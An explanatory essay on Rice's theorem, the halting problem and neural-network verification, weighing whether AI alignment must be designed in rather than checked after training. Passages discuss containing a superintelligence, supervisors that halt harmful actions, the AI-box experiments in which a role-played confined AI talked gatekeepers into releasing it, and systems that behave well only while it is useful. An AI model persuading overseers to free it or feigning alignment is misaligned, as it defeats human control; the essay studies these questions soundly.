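# Rice's Theorem and Correct-by-Construction Design as an Argument for Building Aligned AI Rather Than Checking It

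## The argument for building over checking

Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether the program behaves in some chosen way. Software engineers can still produce programs that they know to be correct, often by developing the program and the proof of its correctness together, which is called correct-by-construction design. Some writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from these two facts that developers should design an AI system to be safe from the start, because nobody will be able to establish its safety by examining it once it is finished.

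### Programs, behaviour and trained networks

A program is a list of instructions that a computer follows to turn an input into an output. Two programs with very different texts can behave identically. For example, one program might add whole numbers column by column, carrying as needed, while another starts at the first number and counts up one at a time, for as many steps as the second number. The counting program is far slower, but both give the same answer for every pair of numbers. A behavioural property depends only on what a program outputs for each input. "Gives the right sum for every pair" is a behavioural property, but "is under fifty lines long" is not, because two programs with identical behaviour can differ in length. A behavioural property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it, which includes nearly everything anyone would want to know about a program.

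A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. The adder's specification is that the output equals *a* + *b* for all whole numbers *a* and *b*. Given a specification, "this program is correct" becomes a mathematical claim that someone can prove or refute.

The person who wrote the adder can explain every line of it. Engineers write only part of a neural network. The network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by a very large set of other numbers (the weights), adds up the results, passes them through a simple fixed function, and repeats this through many layers until the last numbers encode an output. Engineers write the fairly short code that does the multiplying, but an automatic process called training sets the weights. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly shifts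 each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large language model has billions of weights, and no engineer picked any of them for a reason, so no engineer can explain the finished network the way the adder's author can explain the adder.

Here, an AI system is *aligned* if it reliably does what its makers intend, including on inputs that nobody has tried. *Building* means constructing a system together with a proof that it meets its specification. *Checking* means taking a finished system and trying to prove or refute that it meets its specification. Testing, in which people run the system on a sample of inputs and look at the results, is weaker than both because it can expose faults but can't rule them out on inputs outside the sample.

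### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavioural property.
2. Alignment is a nontrivial behavioural property, and a trained neural network is an arbitrary program.
3. Engineers can construct software together with a proof that it meets its specification.
4. Engineers could construct AI systems in the same way, with alignment as the specification.

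Therefore the makers of AI systems should design alignment in, and should not train a system first and inspect it for alignment afterwards.

Premise 1 is Rice's theorem. An algorithm, in this premise, is a step-by-step procedure a computer can carry out. *Rice's Theorem*, an explanatory page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives the practical corollary that no fully general procedure can check whether a piece of code is free of bugs.

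Premise 2 connects the theorem to AI through two independent claims. The first is that alignment depends only on which outputs a system gives for which inputs, so it is the kind of property Rice's theorem covers. The second is that the checker receives a trained network in the condition the theorem assumes, with no restriction on its form and no explanation of why it works.

Without premise 3, the argument would prove too much. Rice's theorem applies to adders and payroll systems as much as to AI, and if it made all knowledge of a program's behaviour impossible, nobody could write dependable software. Engineers do write it, and the defender of the argument explains this by saying that they never start from an arbitrary program. Premise 4 then extrapolates from adders and operating systems to minds. It is by far the boldest of the four premises, if only because an adder can be specified in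 one line and nobody has written a comparable specification of alignment.

### Who has made the argument

The preference for design goes back at least to 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. It described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would require. "Friendly AI" was his name for a system whose goals accord with human good. His reasons came partly from his own earlier mistakes. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled looking back in late 2002 at his AI proposals of 1997 and realising that, insofar as they were coherent at all, they would have ended in disaster. He wrote that, given his ignorance at the time, the only rule that could have saved him was to take no step forward until he positively knew that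 the ground held no mine.

The logical core of the view appears in Yudkowsky's *Nonsentient Optimizers* (2008), although the property at issue there is sentience, not friendliness. An AI that predicts people will build models of them, and its designers might want a test that guarantees that none of those models is itself a conscious person. Alternatively, they might want to build one powerful AI that is not conscious. Yudkowsky found the second task much less worrisome because "I only need to pick one design that is not sentient", whereas the test must rule out sentience in models that are good enough to predict what conscious humans will decide. A reader objected that whatever calculation convinces a designer that the design is not sentient is already a test for sentience, if a narrow one. That seems right. The builder still needs a test, but it has to work on only one design, which the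 builder can shape to make the test easy.

Another reader of the same post used chess as an example. A chess programmer can probably prove from the source code that every move the program makes will be legal, without knowing which moves it will make. It is therefore possible to be certain that a system will never do certain things without being able to predict what it will do next.

In a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) took his engineering model from computer chips. Chip makers cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors once it has shipped, so they prove the design valid beforehand. Humans guide the proof and a machine verifies the steps, which makes a proof of ten billion steps as trustworthy as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that rewrote its own code under the same discipline might keep its goals through a great many rewrites.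 He wrote elsewhere that such a proof would establish that the AI always tries to act well, given a precise definition of trying and provided the transistors work, but not how the world turns out.

By 2013, well-informed critics were challenging this view. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of an October meeting where Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser defended MIRI's plans. Yudkowsky said he knew of no technique that could take a powerful cognitive engine "built of arbitrary stuff" and turn it into a Friendly AI. He allowed that one might exist but said he was not counting on it. Behind this were the worries that any single change a system makes to itself could be fatal, and that a superintelligence will operate in circumstances no earlier test has sampled, so a good record in testing may not carry over. Both are engineering worries that do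 not depend on Rice's theorem.

Yudkowsky did not ask for a proof of every component, either. He said he would be basically happy to put a vision module with statistically learned parameters into a Friendly AI, so long as people understood the learning algorithm and the module made no decisions about what to do. He objected to starting with a conglomerate of whatever works, because he thought a designer probably could not fit a safe architecture on top of it afterward. He thought a designer who started with a safe architecture would find many places inside it where any method would serve.

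*Design, Implement and Verify* (2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explicitly connects the design-first conclusion to Rice's theorem. Unlike Yudkowsky, it does not regard AI as an existential threat, because it holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities across the whole range of human tasks) is much harder to create than he supposes. The post says that the default way of thinking about alignment treats friendliness as a function that takes in an AI and returns yes or no. By Rice's theorem no program computes that function, so the post argues that the alignment problem, as people usually conceive it, is impossible to solve. It concedes that the same reasoning would seem to rule out useful software, and gives the same answer as premise 3, that programmers develop software along with an understanding of why it does what they want, ideally with mechanical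 verification of some of its properties.

The post argues that it is pointless to try "to verify an arbitrarily complex, opaque blob after the fact". It also argues that it is pointless to run one enormous neural network on a great deal of hardware and hope for general intelligence, since either nothing remarkable will come out or the result will lack the desired safety properties. (Large networks have since become much more capable than the first outcome allows, which leaves the second.) The post quotes alignment researchers who suspected that one would have to "open up the black box" and train on a model's structure as well as its behaviour. It calls even this an understatement, because the phrase suggests that somebody first hands over a closed box and the thinking starts only then.

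The same author also sees no point in solving alignment by pure thought before building anything, and thinks design, implementation and verification have to advance together. Yudkowsky also prefers building to checking, but his 2008 rule requires enough of the design to come first for the builder to know that it is safe to proceed, so the two disagree about whether building can start yet.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) gave the most formal version of the argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and it was published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They assume a judge function exists, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They then apply Rice's theorem to conclude that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI, whether its outputs always pass. Since engineers could still compose an unlimited number of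 provably aligned systems from a finite stock of proven parts, they argue that alignment should be guaranteed by an AI's architecture rather than imposed on a finished model.

### Which premises are in dispute

The most common reply is that nobody needs to classify all programs, only to know about the one at hand. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this reply to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which had used results like Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can predict what it does, despite Rice's theorem. Defenders of building accept this reply and depend on it to avoid the conclusion that safe AI is impossible. But it also supports checking,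 because if a developer needs to know about only one network, Rice's theorem does not show that the developer cannot find out after training. The reply therefore challenges the word "arbitrary" in premise 2 but not premise 1.

Nobody in this debate contests premise 1, which is a theorem.

Theorists disagree about premise 2. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) sides with Melo and colleagues, arguing that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AGI without sometimes making mistakes, missing some safe systems, or taking too long to be practical. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) built a separate formalism for traits people want in machines, such as being moral or contained. Contrary to Alfonseca and colleagues, he found that Rice's theorem does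 not in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine has a given trait. A commenter on the LessWrong post disputed the other half of the premise, objecting that large neural networks are not arbitrary programs, because they have a lot of structure that a checker can use.

Both sides accept the modest form of Premise 3, that engineers *can* build software together with its proof. CSER's researchers cite a formal guarantee that an operating system is correctly implemented. The same reader objected to the LessWrong author's stronger claim, that design, implementation and verification *must* go together. The reader pointed out that mathematicians understood Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, long before computers existed, and complained that the post leaps from the mathematics of computation to advice about project management.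 In reply, the author no longer relied on the theorem and claimed only that creating AI is no easier than writing other software, so methods that fail for other software will fail for AI as well.

Two machine-learning researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky about premise 4 at the 2013 meeting. Jacob Steinhardt was not convinced that safety has to be built in from the ground up. He suggested that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add the results. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, observed that nobody could see internally how the perceptual systems of the day classified things, and doubted that an AI containing such parts would necessarily be dangerous. He asked at what level of a system its overall goals begin to matter, and why Yudkowsky seemed to place that at the very lowest. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind,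 had raised a different objection in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that anyone who tries to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and will also take longer than somebody else takes to build the first powerful AGI.

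## What Rice's theorem proves

Both sides of the dispute accept Rice's theorem but disagree about how much follows from it. The answer depends on the theorem's exact wording, because the theorem rules out one particular kind of checker and leaves several others possible. The usual proof starts from an older result about the simpler question of whether a program ever stops.

### The halting problem

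A program *halts* if it eventually finishes running. A program that adds two numbers halts, but one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. It is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the correct answer in every case.

To see why, suppose someone has a halting checker, H. Given the text of a program and an input, H always answers correctly, "yes" or "no", whether the program halts on that input. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so a program can take another program's text as its input, or even its own. We could then write a program D that uses H. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to check whether p halts when its input is its own text. If H outputs "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "no", D halts at once.

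When D then runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "yes, D halts" and halts if H outputs "no". H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that this argument, commonly credited to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, does not appear there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number one after another, and the paper never uses the word "halt". The logician Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 textbook introduced the name "halting problem". Turing did prove that no algorithm can decide whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu call this the printing problem and regard it as almost identical to the halting problem, because each converts easily into the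 other. Printing becomes halting if the program is changed to stop as soon as it prints the symbol, and halting becomes printing if the program is changed to print a special symbol just before it stops.

Only some cases of the halting problem are hard. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. If it is stuck in a repeating loop, running it will show that too, because the machine will return to exactly the same state as before. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the difficulty lies with programs that run forever without repeating themselves, such as one that searches larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist. However long we run such a program, we can't tell from the run alone whether it is about to succeed.

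### The theorem and its proof

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, worked with sets of whole numbers that some program can list. He proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can take a program that lists a set and decide whether the set has the property. Textbooks now usually state the theorem for a program's whole input-output behaviour, and not only for the collection of its outputs. In that form it reads:

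> Let P be a behavioural property that at least one program has and at least one program lacks. Then no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program, always halt, and correctly output whether the program has P.

A program's behaviour includes whether it gives an output at all, so two programs behave identically if, for every input, either both give the same output or neither ever gives one.

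For the proof, suppose there were such an algorithm for some property P, and call it C. Let N be a program that loops forever on every input and so never answers. Assume for the moment that N lacks P. At least one program has P, so pick one and call it G. Now take any program T and any input x, and suppose that somebody wants to know whether T halts on x. Write a new program Q, which does the following with its own input n:

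1. Run T on x, and throw away whatever it outputs.
2. Run G on n, and output the result.

T and x are fixed in Q's text, so they don't depend on n. If T halts on x, Q always reaches step 2 and outputs whatever G would output. Q therefore behaves exactly like G, and since P depends only on behaviour, Q has P. If T never halts on x, Q never gets past step 1, so it behaves exactly like N and lacks P.

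So Q has P exactly when T halts on x. A program can write Q, and nobody needs to run Q, because C works on its text. If C existed, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by writing Q and applying C to it. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so C cannot exist.

For example, let P be "gives the right sum for every pair of numbers" and let G be the program that adds column by column. Q runs T on x and then uses G to add its two input numbers. An infallible checker of adding programs would have to approve Q if T halts on x and reject it otherwise, even though T may have nothing to do with addition.

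The proof assumed that N, the program that never answers, lacks P. If N has P, we can apply the same proof to the opposite property, "lacks P", which is also behavioural, holds for some programs but not others, and does not hold for N. So no algorithm decides "lacks P". Swapping the yes and no answers of a checker for P would give a checker for "lacks P", so there is no checker for P either.

"Never sends an email" is a property of this kind, if every email counts as part of a program's output. N never does anything, so it has this property, and the proof has to use the opposite one, "sends an email on at least one input". G can be a program that sends one email on every input. Q then runs T on x inside a simulation that intercepts any emails T tries to send, and if T halts, Q sends a real one. Without the interception, T might send an email and then run forever, so Q would have sent an email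 although T never halted. With it, Q sends an email exactly when T halts on x, so a perfect checker for "never sends an email" would solve the halting problem. This is Turing's printing problem with an email in place of the symbol. Hamkins and Nenu also give a direct proof for printing that does not use the halting problem. In their proof, a program runs the supposed checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

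### What fails without each condition

Rice wrote that no general method can obtain any information at all about a set from a program that lists it, but added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem is about a single algorithm that decides a property of behaviour for every program, always answers and is never wrong, when inputs and memory have no limit. If any one of these conditions is missing, the conclusion can fail.

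The first requirement is that one algorithm must cover all programs. For a single program, a correct algorithm always exists, because either the algorithm that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is right about it. The only difficulty is finding out which. The same holds for any finite list of programs, where the algorithm can be a table of answers. So no question about one particular program is undecidable in the sense of Rice's theorem, though it can still be extremely hard. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints another digit for each pair it finds. It prints digits forever if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody knows. Rice's theorem does not distinguish this program from one that prints a fixed sentence and stops.

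An infinite family of programs can also have a perfect checker if the family is narrow enough. Consider programs that take a number n and use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, with no loops. Every such program computes a polynomial, so a checker can determine whether a program always outputs n² by multiplying everything out. It accepts (n + 1) × (n + 1) − 2n − 1, for example, because that comes to n². This works for every program in the family and every value of n. The proof of Rice's theorem does not apply because Q has to run an arbitrary program T, and a program without loops cannot do that.

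The next condition is that the checker always answers. Without it, a checker for "sends an email on at least one input" is easy to write. It runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. If the program sends an email on any input, the checker eventually finds it. Otherwise, the checker runs forever. This method cannot confirm "never sends an email", because no finite search is enough. Rice proved more generally, for his sets, that if the empty set has a property and some other set lacks it, no procedure can confirm the property in exactly the cases where it holds. This matters for safety because a program that does nothing breaks no prohibition. Prohibitions therefore tend to be properties that a general procedure can refute but cannot always confirm.

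A checker can always give an answer if it is allowed to make mistakes. For example, it could run a program for a million steps on each of the first thousand inputs and approve it if no email goes out. It would wrongly approve a program that waits more than a million steps before sending an email. This is the usual weakness of testing.

Engineers can avoid this kind of mistake without waiting forever by allowing the checker a third response. A *sound* checker never approves a program that lacks the property, but it may output "don't know". In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) applied Rice's theorem to a verifier that takes a program and a claim about it and always outputs either "true" or "don't know". They imposed two mild requirements: the verifier can prove at least one claim about every program, and whenever it proves a claim, it also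 proves any weaker one on its list. A verifier is *complete* if it approves every true claim. They showed that a sound verifier of behavioural claims that meets these requirements can be complete only if each claim on its list holds for all programs or for none. So if the list includes a claim worth checking, the verifier will output "don't know" for some programs for which that claim is true.

Cousot and colleagues show, however, that an incomplete sound verifier is never the best one possible. Suppose that a verifier outputs "don't know" about some program R, although the claim is true of R. Somebody can add a line that makes the verifier output "true" for R and changes nothing else. The new verifier is still sound, and it proves the claim for one more program. Making this improvement requires already knowing that the claim holds for R, and the lemma gives no method for finding that out.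 A verifier that outputs "don't know" about every program is also sound, so soundness alone doesn't show that a checker is useful.

How much the "don't know" answers matter depends on which programs receive them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Design, Implement and Verify* claimed that a checker could confine them to "really contrived problems that don't appear in real life". Rice's theorem neither supports nor contradicts this claim. It implies that every sound checker that always answers must return "don't know" for some programs, but not how often people write such programs.

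The theorem also covers only behavioural properties. A checker can find out whether a program is under fifty lines long by counting them, and whether it halts on the input 0 within a thousand steps by running it for that long. Cousot and colleagues use step counts as examples of properties that are not behavioural, since two programs with the same outputs can take very different amounts of time. Properties of the code can also guarantee something about behaviour. If only one instruction in a programming language can send an email, and programs in that language cannot write and run new code, then a checker can approve every program whose text does not contain that instruction, and none of the approved programs will ever send an email. This checker is sound, but it is incomplete because it also rejects harmless programs that contain the instruction but never run it.

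Some properties of a program's code are also undecidable, such as whether its last line ever runs. Rice's theorem does not cover this property directly, because it depends on how the program is written. But if we put T in front of the last line, a checker for this property would tell us whether T halts. Cousot and colleagues also cite Andrea Asperti's extension of the theorem to certain properties that take running time or memory into account.

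Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. The same LessWrong commenter remarked that it doesn't apply to programs that fit in the universe, which is correct in principle. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs for long enough, it must either halt or return to an earlier state and loop forever. A checker can run the machine on each input that fits in the memory and wait to see which happens. In practice, a memory of just a million on-off switches has 2^1,000,000 states, a number more than 300,000 digits long, so no physical computer could finish the job by brute force. Perfect checking with a memory limit is therefore possible in principle but may be impractical, depending on whether a faster method exists for the particular program. Limiting the inputs alone does not help, because with unlimited memory even the question of whether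 a program halts on one fixed input is undecidable.

### True facts that a proof system misses

Rice's theorem does not rule out proving that one particular program has the property, but the attempt may fail. A *proof system* is a fixed set of rules that lets a simple program check whether a given text is a valid proof, and it is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound proof system fails to prove some true facts about particular programs, and it is possible to describe one of those programs.

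Let E be a program that goes through all possible texts, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a valid proof, in a chosen sound proof system, of the statement "E never sends an email". (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text.) If E finds such a proof, it sends an email. If a proof existed, E would find it and send an email, and the system would have proved something false, which a sound system never does. So no proof exists, and E searches forever without sending an email. The statement is therefore true, but the system can't prove it.

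Anyone who accepts that the system is sound can follow this reasoning and be confident about E. They could also add the assumption of soundness as a new rule, and the stronger system would prove the statement, but it would have its own E.

E is an artificial program with no practical use, but every sound proof system misses infinitely many true statements of the form "T never halts on x". Suppose a sound system could prove all but finitely many of them. Then someone could build a halting checker that looks up the exceptions in a table and, for every other case, searches through all proofs while simulating T on x. If T halts, the simulation would show it, and if T never halts, the table or the search would. Since no halting checker exists, no sound system can do this. As with the "don't know" answers, it does not follow that the missing statements include any that an engineer would want to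 prove.

### Programs that always halt

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on the possibility that Q runs forever. This suggests writing software only in languages where every program halts. One way to guarantee halting is to make programs calculate how many times a loop will repeat before the loop starts. Mathematicians call the functions that such programs compute *primitive recursive*. They include addition, multiplication and most of the arithmetic that people use.

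The remedy is not enough. The commenter on *Design, Implement and Verify* showed why with a strange program for adding two numbers, a and b. It contains some other program T, and it works like this:

1. Run T for a steps.
2. If T has halted by then, output a + b − 1.
3. Otherwise, output a + b.

This program always halts, because it runs T for a limited number of steps and then does one sum. If T never halts, the program reaches step 3 and gives the right answer for every pair. If T halts, say at its millionth step, the program is right whenever a is less than a million and wrong by one whenever a is a million or more. The program therefore adds correctly for all pairs if and only if T never halts, so an algorithm that could tell which always-halting programs add correctly would solve the halting problem.

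Testing would not help much either. If T halts at its millionth step, a tester could try every value of a from 0 to 999,999 without finding an error. The commenter did not think this matters for calculator makers, since nobody writes software whose behaviour depends on an arbitrary program in this way.

Rice had already seen that his theorem still applies when the programs listing his sets are guaranteed to halt. We can turn any program that lists a nonempty set into an always-halting program that lists the same set, by having it repeat an earlier entry whenever the next one isn't ready. A method that could decide a nontrivial property of the listed sets from always-halting programs could therefore decide it for any program that lists a nonempty set, which is impossible. He noted that the theorem also applies when the programs compute primitive recursive functions.

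A guarantee of halting does make some questions decidable. For example, a checker can find out whether an always-halting program outputs 5 when given 2 and 3 by running it. Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield published a theorem in 1957, which Ceitin proved separately, about how far a general method can go. For always-halting programs as a whole, an algorithm that reads the program's text can decide exactly the same behavioural properties as one that can only feed the program inputs and look at the outputs. The second kind has to stop after a finite number of inputs, so it can decide only properties that a finite number of outputs settles. Neither kind can therefore decide whether a program adds every pair of numbers correctly. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) characterises exactly which properties are decidable for narrower classes, including the primitive recursive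 functions and the functions that a program can compute in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. The characterisation uses a version of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how short a description of something can be.

### Two grades of correctness

The adding examples don't distinguish between two demands that someone might make of a program. Suppose there is a judge function like the one Melo and colleagues assumed. The weaker demand, which computer scientists call *partial correctness*, is that the program never gives an output the judge function disapproves. The stronger demand, *total correctness*, is that the program answers every input and the judge function approves every answer. The program N, which never answers, is partially correct for any judge function because it never gives an unacceptable output, but it is not totally correct for any of them.

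Logicians rank undecidable questions by difficulty in the *arithmetical hierarchy*. They write each question as a statement that begins with phrases such as "there is" and "for every" and ends with a condition that a program can check in a finite time. The more often the two phrases alternate, the higher the question ranks. "T halts on x" means that *there is* a number of steps after which T has halted. Partial correctness means that *for every* input and every number of steps, the program has not given a disapproved output by then. Both are on the first level because each uses only one kind of phrase. Running a program can confirm that it halts. It can also refute partial correctness, because a violation consists of one input and one bad output, which the search that worked for emails will find.

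Total correctness means that *for every* input, *there is* a number of steps after which the program has given an approved output. Because the definition alternates these two quantifiers, total correctness belongs on the second level. Running the program can't confirm it, because there are infinitely many inputs to try, and can't always refute it either. If a program has produced no output for the input 7 after a billion steps, it may be stuck or it may be about to answer.

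The second level is harder than the first. To compare problems, logicians use a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts, though no algorithm can do this. With the device, anyone could decide partial correctness by writing a program that searches for a disapproved output and halts when it finds one, then using the device to find out whether the search halts. The device would not be enough to decide total correctness. Hamkins and Nenu explain this for the main question in Turing's paper, which is whether a program prints infinitely many digits. A program does so if, for every number n, there is a stage at which it has printed at least n digits. They show that every question of the form "for every, there is" can be converted into Turing's question, and that the halting device cannot decide it.

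Turing's question can in turn be converted into a question about total correctness. Given a program that prints digits, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs the first program until it has printed n digits, and then outputs 0. If the judge function always accepts 0, the second program is totally correct exactly when the first prints digits forever.

Q, which runs T on x before it adds, gives the right sum for every pair if and only if T halts on x. The commenter's program does so if and only if its own T never halts. A checker for "adds correctly" would have to settle both kinds of question, so no general procedure can confirm every correct adder or refute every incorrect one. If the program is guaranteed to halt, it can fail only by giving a wrong sum, which a search will eventually find. The problem then drops to the first level of the arithmetical hierarchy, but it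 is still undecidable.

A deadline has the same effect as a guarantee of halting. Suppose the specification requires an acceptable answer within a million steps. A program that has not answered by then has failed, so any violation shows up within a million steps on a single input. If the specification also covers only finitely many inputs, a checker can decide whether the program meets it by running the program on each one, provided there are few enough to test in practice.

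## Whether the theorem applies to trained networks and to alignment

Premise 2 is that alignment is a behavioural property and that a trained network is an arbitrary program. If either claim is false, Rice's theorem does not rule out checking a network for alignment. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues defended a version of both claims in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), the paper the CSER researchers replied to.

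### Harm as a property of programs

Alfonseca and colleagues consider a hypothetical algorithm, Harm, that decides whether running any program R on any input D will harm humans. To show that Harm cannot exist, they write a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then carries out a harmful action. As in the email example, HaltHarm reaches that action exactly when T halts, so Harm would solve the halting problem.

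So no algorithm can predict harm for every program. To extend this result to superintelligence, the authors assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer). They also assume that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no procedure can stop every harmful action by the machine while allowing every harmless one.

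This assumption gives the argument some force against a single machine, because one program can receive infinitely many inputs. If R runs whatever program is in its input and does what that program tells it to do, no algorithm can answer "will R cause harm on input D?" for every D. But a machine that can simulate every program need not be dangerous on any input. For example, an emulator could run any program a user types in, but have no network connection and no output except a light that comes on when the program finishes. Given enough memory, it can simulate every Turing machine, and its maker still knows that it will never send an email.

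Containment does not always need a prediction, either. The authors' control procedure consults Harm before it lets R start. A supervising program could instead let R run and halt it when it attempts the harmful operation. In the HaltHarm example, this supervisor would not have to determine whether T halts. It would have to recognise a harmful operation, but the authors already assume a precise account of harm. However, real harm can come from a series of steps that each look innocent, and to stop the series early the supervisor would need to predict where it leads.

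Alfonseca and colleagues grant that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that checkers with a small error rate are possible. They doubt that restricted classes will help with superintelligence, because people will write it in Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation. But an adder written in such a language still belongs to a restricted class.

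Treating "harms humans" as a property of a program is also difficult because the same message can be harmless to one reader and disastrous for another. To apply Rice's theorem, one must first fix a judge function that decides from the input and output alone whether the output is acceptable, as Melo and colleagues do. This leaves out who reads the output, which mattered in a case Fox mentions. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five experiments, talking to a human "gatekeeper" through a text chat, and in three of them he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out.

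### Traits that depend on how a machine works

Fox's main objection to Alfonseca and colleagues is that the traits people want in machines seldom depend on output alone. He calls behavioural traits *semantic* and all others *syntactic*, and Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits.

Containment is one of his examples. Suppose one machine keeps a secret safe, and a second machine writes the secret into its memory, erases it, and then does exactly what the first one does. Both give the same output on every input, but anyone who can watch the second machine's memory can read the secret. If "contained" means that nothing leaks by any route, only the first machine is contained.

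Fox's other examples concern speed. An autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren may have less than a second to choose between driving off a bluff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. Fox argues that a program that deliberates too long in almost every such case should not be called moral, even if its eventual answers are good. He makes a similar point about intelligence by imagining a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. Running time is not a behavioural property, so any trait that includes a time limit is syntactic.

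Fox concludes that the decidability of these traits remains open and adds that they may turn out to be undecidable anyway. Some certainly are. The adding program described earlier runs some program T for *a* steps and gives a wrong sum if T has halted. Suppose it instead runs T for only as many steps as *a* has digits. It then answers every input quickly, and it adds correctly if and only if T never halts. Rice's theorem therefore does not cover the property "adds correctly, within a time limit that grows with the length of the input," but the property is still undecidable. If one fixed deadline applies to all inputs, however, a checker could in principle settle the question. A machine that must answer within a million steps can read at most a million symbols of its input, so the checker would only need to try every input up to that length. The bus has a fixed deadline of this kind.

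Rice's theorem applies even less to traits that concern motives. Suppose an aligned system is one that pursues its makers' goals because it has adopted them, and not because it calculates that behaving well is useful for now. Two systems could then give the same output for every input while only one of them was aligned, so alignment would not be a behavioural property. We can't conclude that alignment in this sense is easy to check, because nobody has defined it precisely enough to ask whether it is decidable. But we can use a verifier to investigate questions about a network's internals. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) allows a property to be any formula over the network's inputs, its outputs and the values in the hidden layers between them.

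A defender of premise 2 can reply that motives matter mainly because they help predict what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried. Two systems that agreed on every input would do the same amount of good and harm. The reply is fair, but it commits the defender to defining alignment by outputs, and someone whose real worry is hidden motives can't cite Rice's theorem to support it.

### Networks with finitely many inputs

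Even if alignment is behavioural, the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and a trained network can be much more restricted. For example, a network that reads 28 by 28 greyscale pictures with 8 bits per pixel has a finite number of possible inputs, 2^6272. It performs the same fixed series of limited-precision additions and multiplications on each picture and always finishes.

One checker, which runs the network on each picture in turn, therefore works for every network of this kind and every behavioural property whose judge function always returns an answer. The proof of Rice's theorem fails here for the same reason it failed for programs without loops. Every behavioural property of such networks is decidable, although no physical computer could get through all the pictures.

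Language models are finite in the same way. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe the transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, as a fixed function that takes a window of at most N tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are 10^5000 possible windows. That number is enormous but finite, so for a single run of a network the obstacle to checking is the amount of computation required.

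Some method might take much less computation than trying every input. Many networks use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, a node that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which ReLU nodes are on and which are off reduces the whole network to linear arithmetic, so a computer can quickly find out whether any input in a given region breaks a given linear rule, such as that the first output always exceeds the second. But *n* nodes have up to 2^n on-off patterns.

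Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed input breaks the rule. But a fast general method for finding such inputs would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. (Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so any exact method will probably be slow on some networks, but we can't tell from this result which ones.

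### What verifiers can handle

*Reluplex* also showed how much an exact method can do despite that result. Its algorithm sets the ReLU conditions aside, solves the linear part, and uses the solution to work out limits on what each node can receive. Those limits often show that a node must be on, or must be off, throughout the region, so the algorithm never has to try both cases for it. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the algorithm could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. The test case was ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each. Each network has about 10^90 possible on-off patterns, yet the algorithm proved several properties of these networks.

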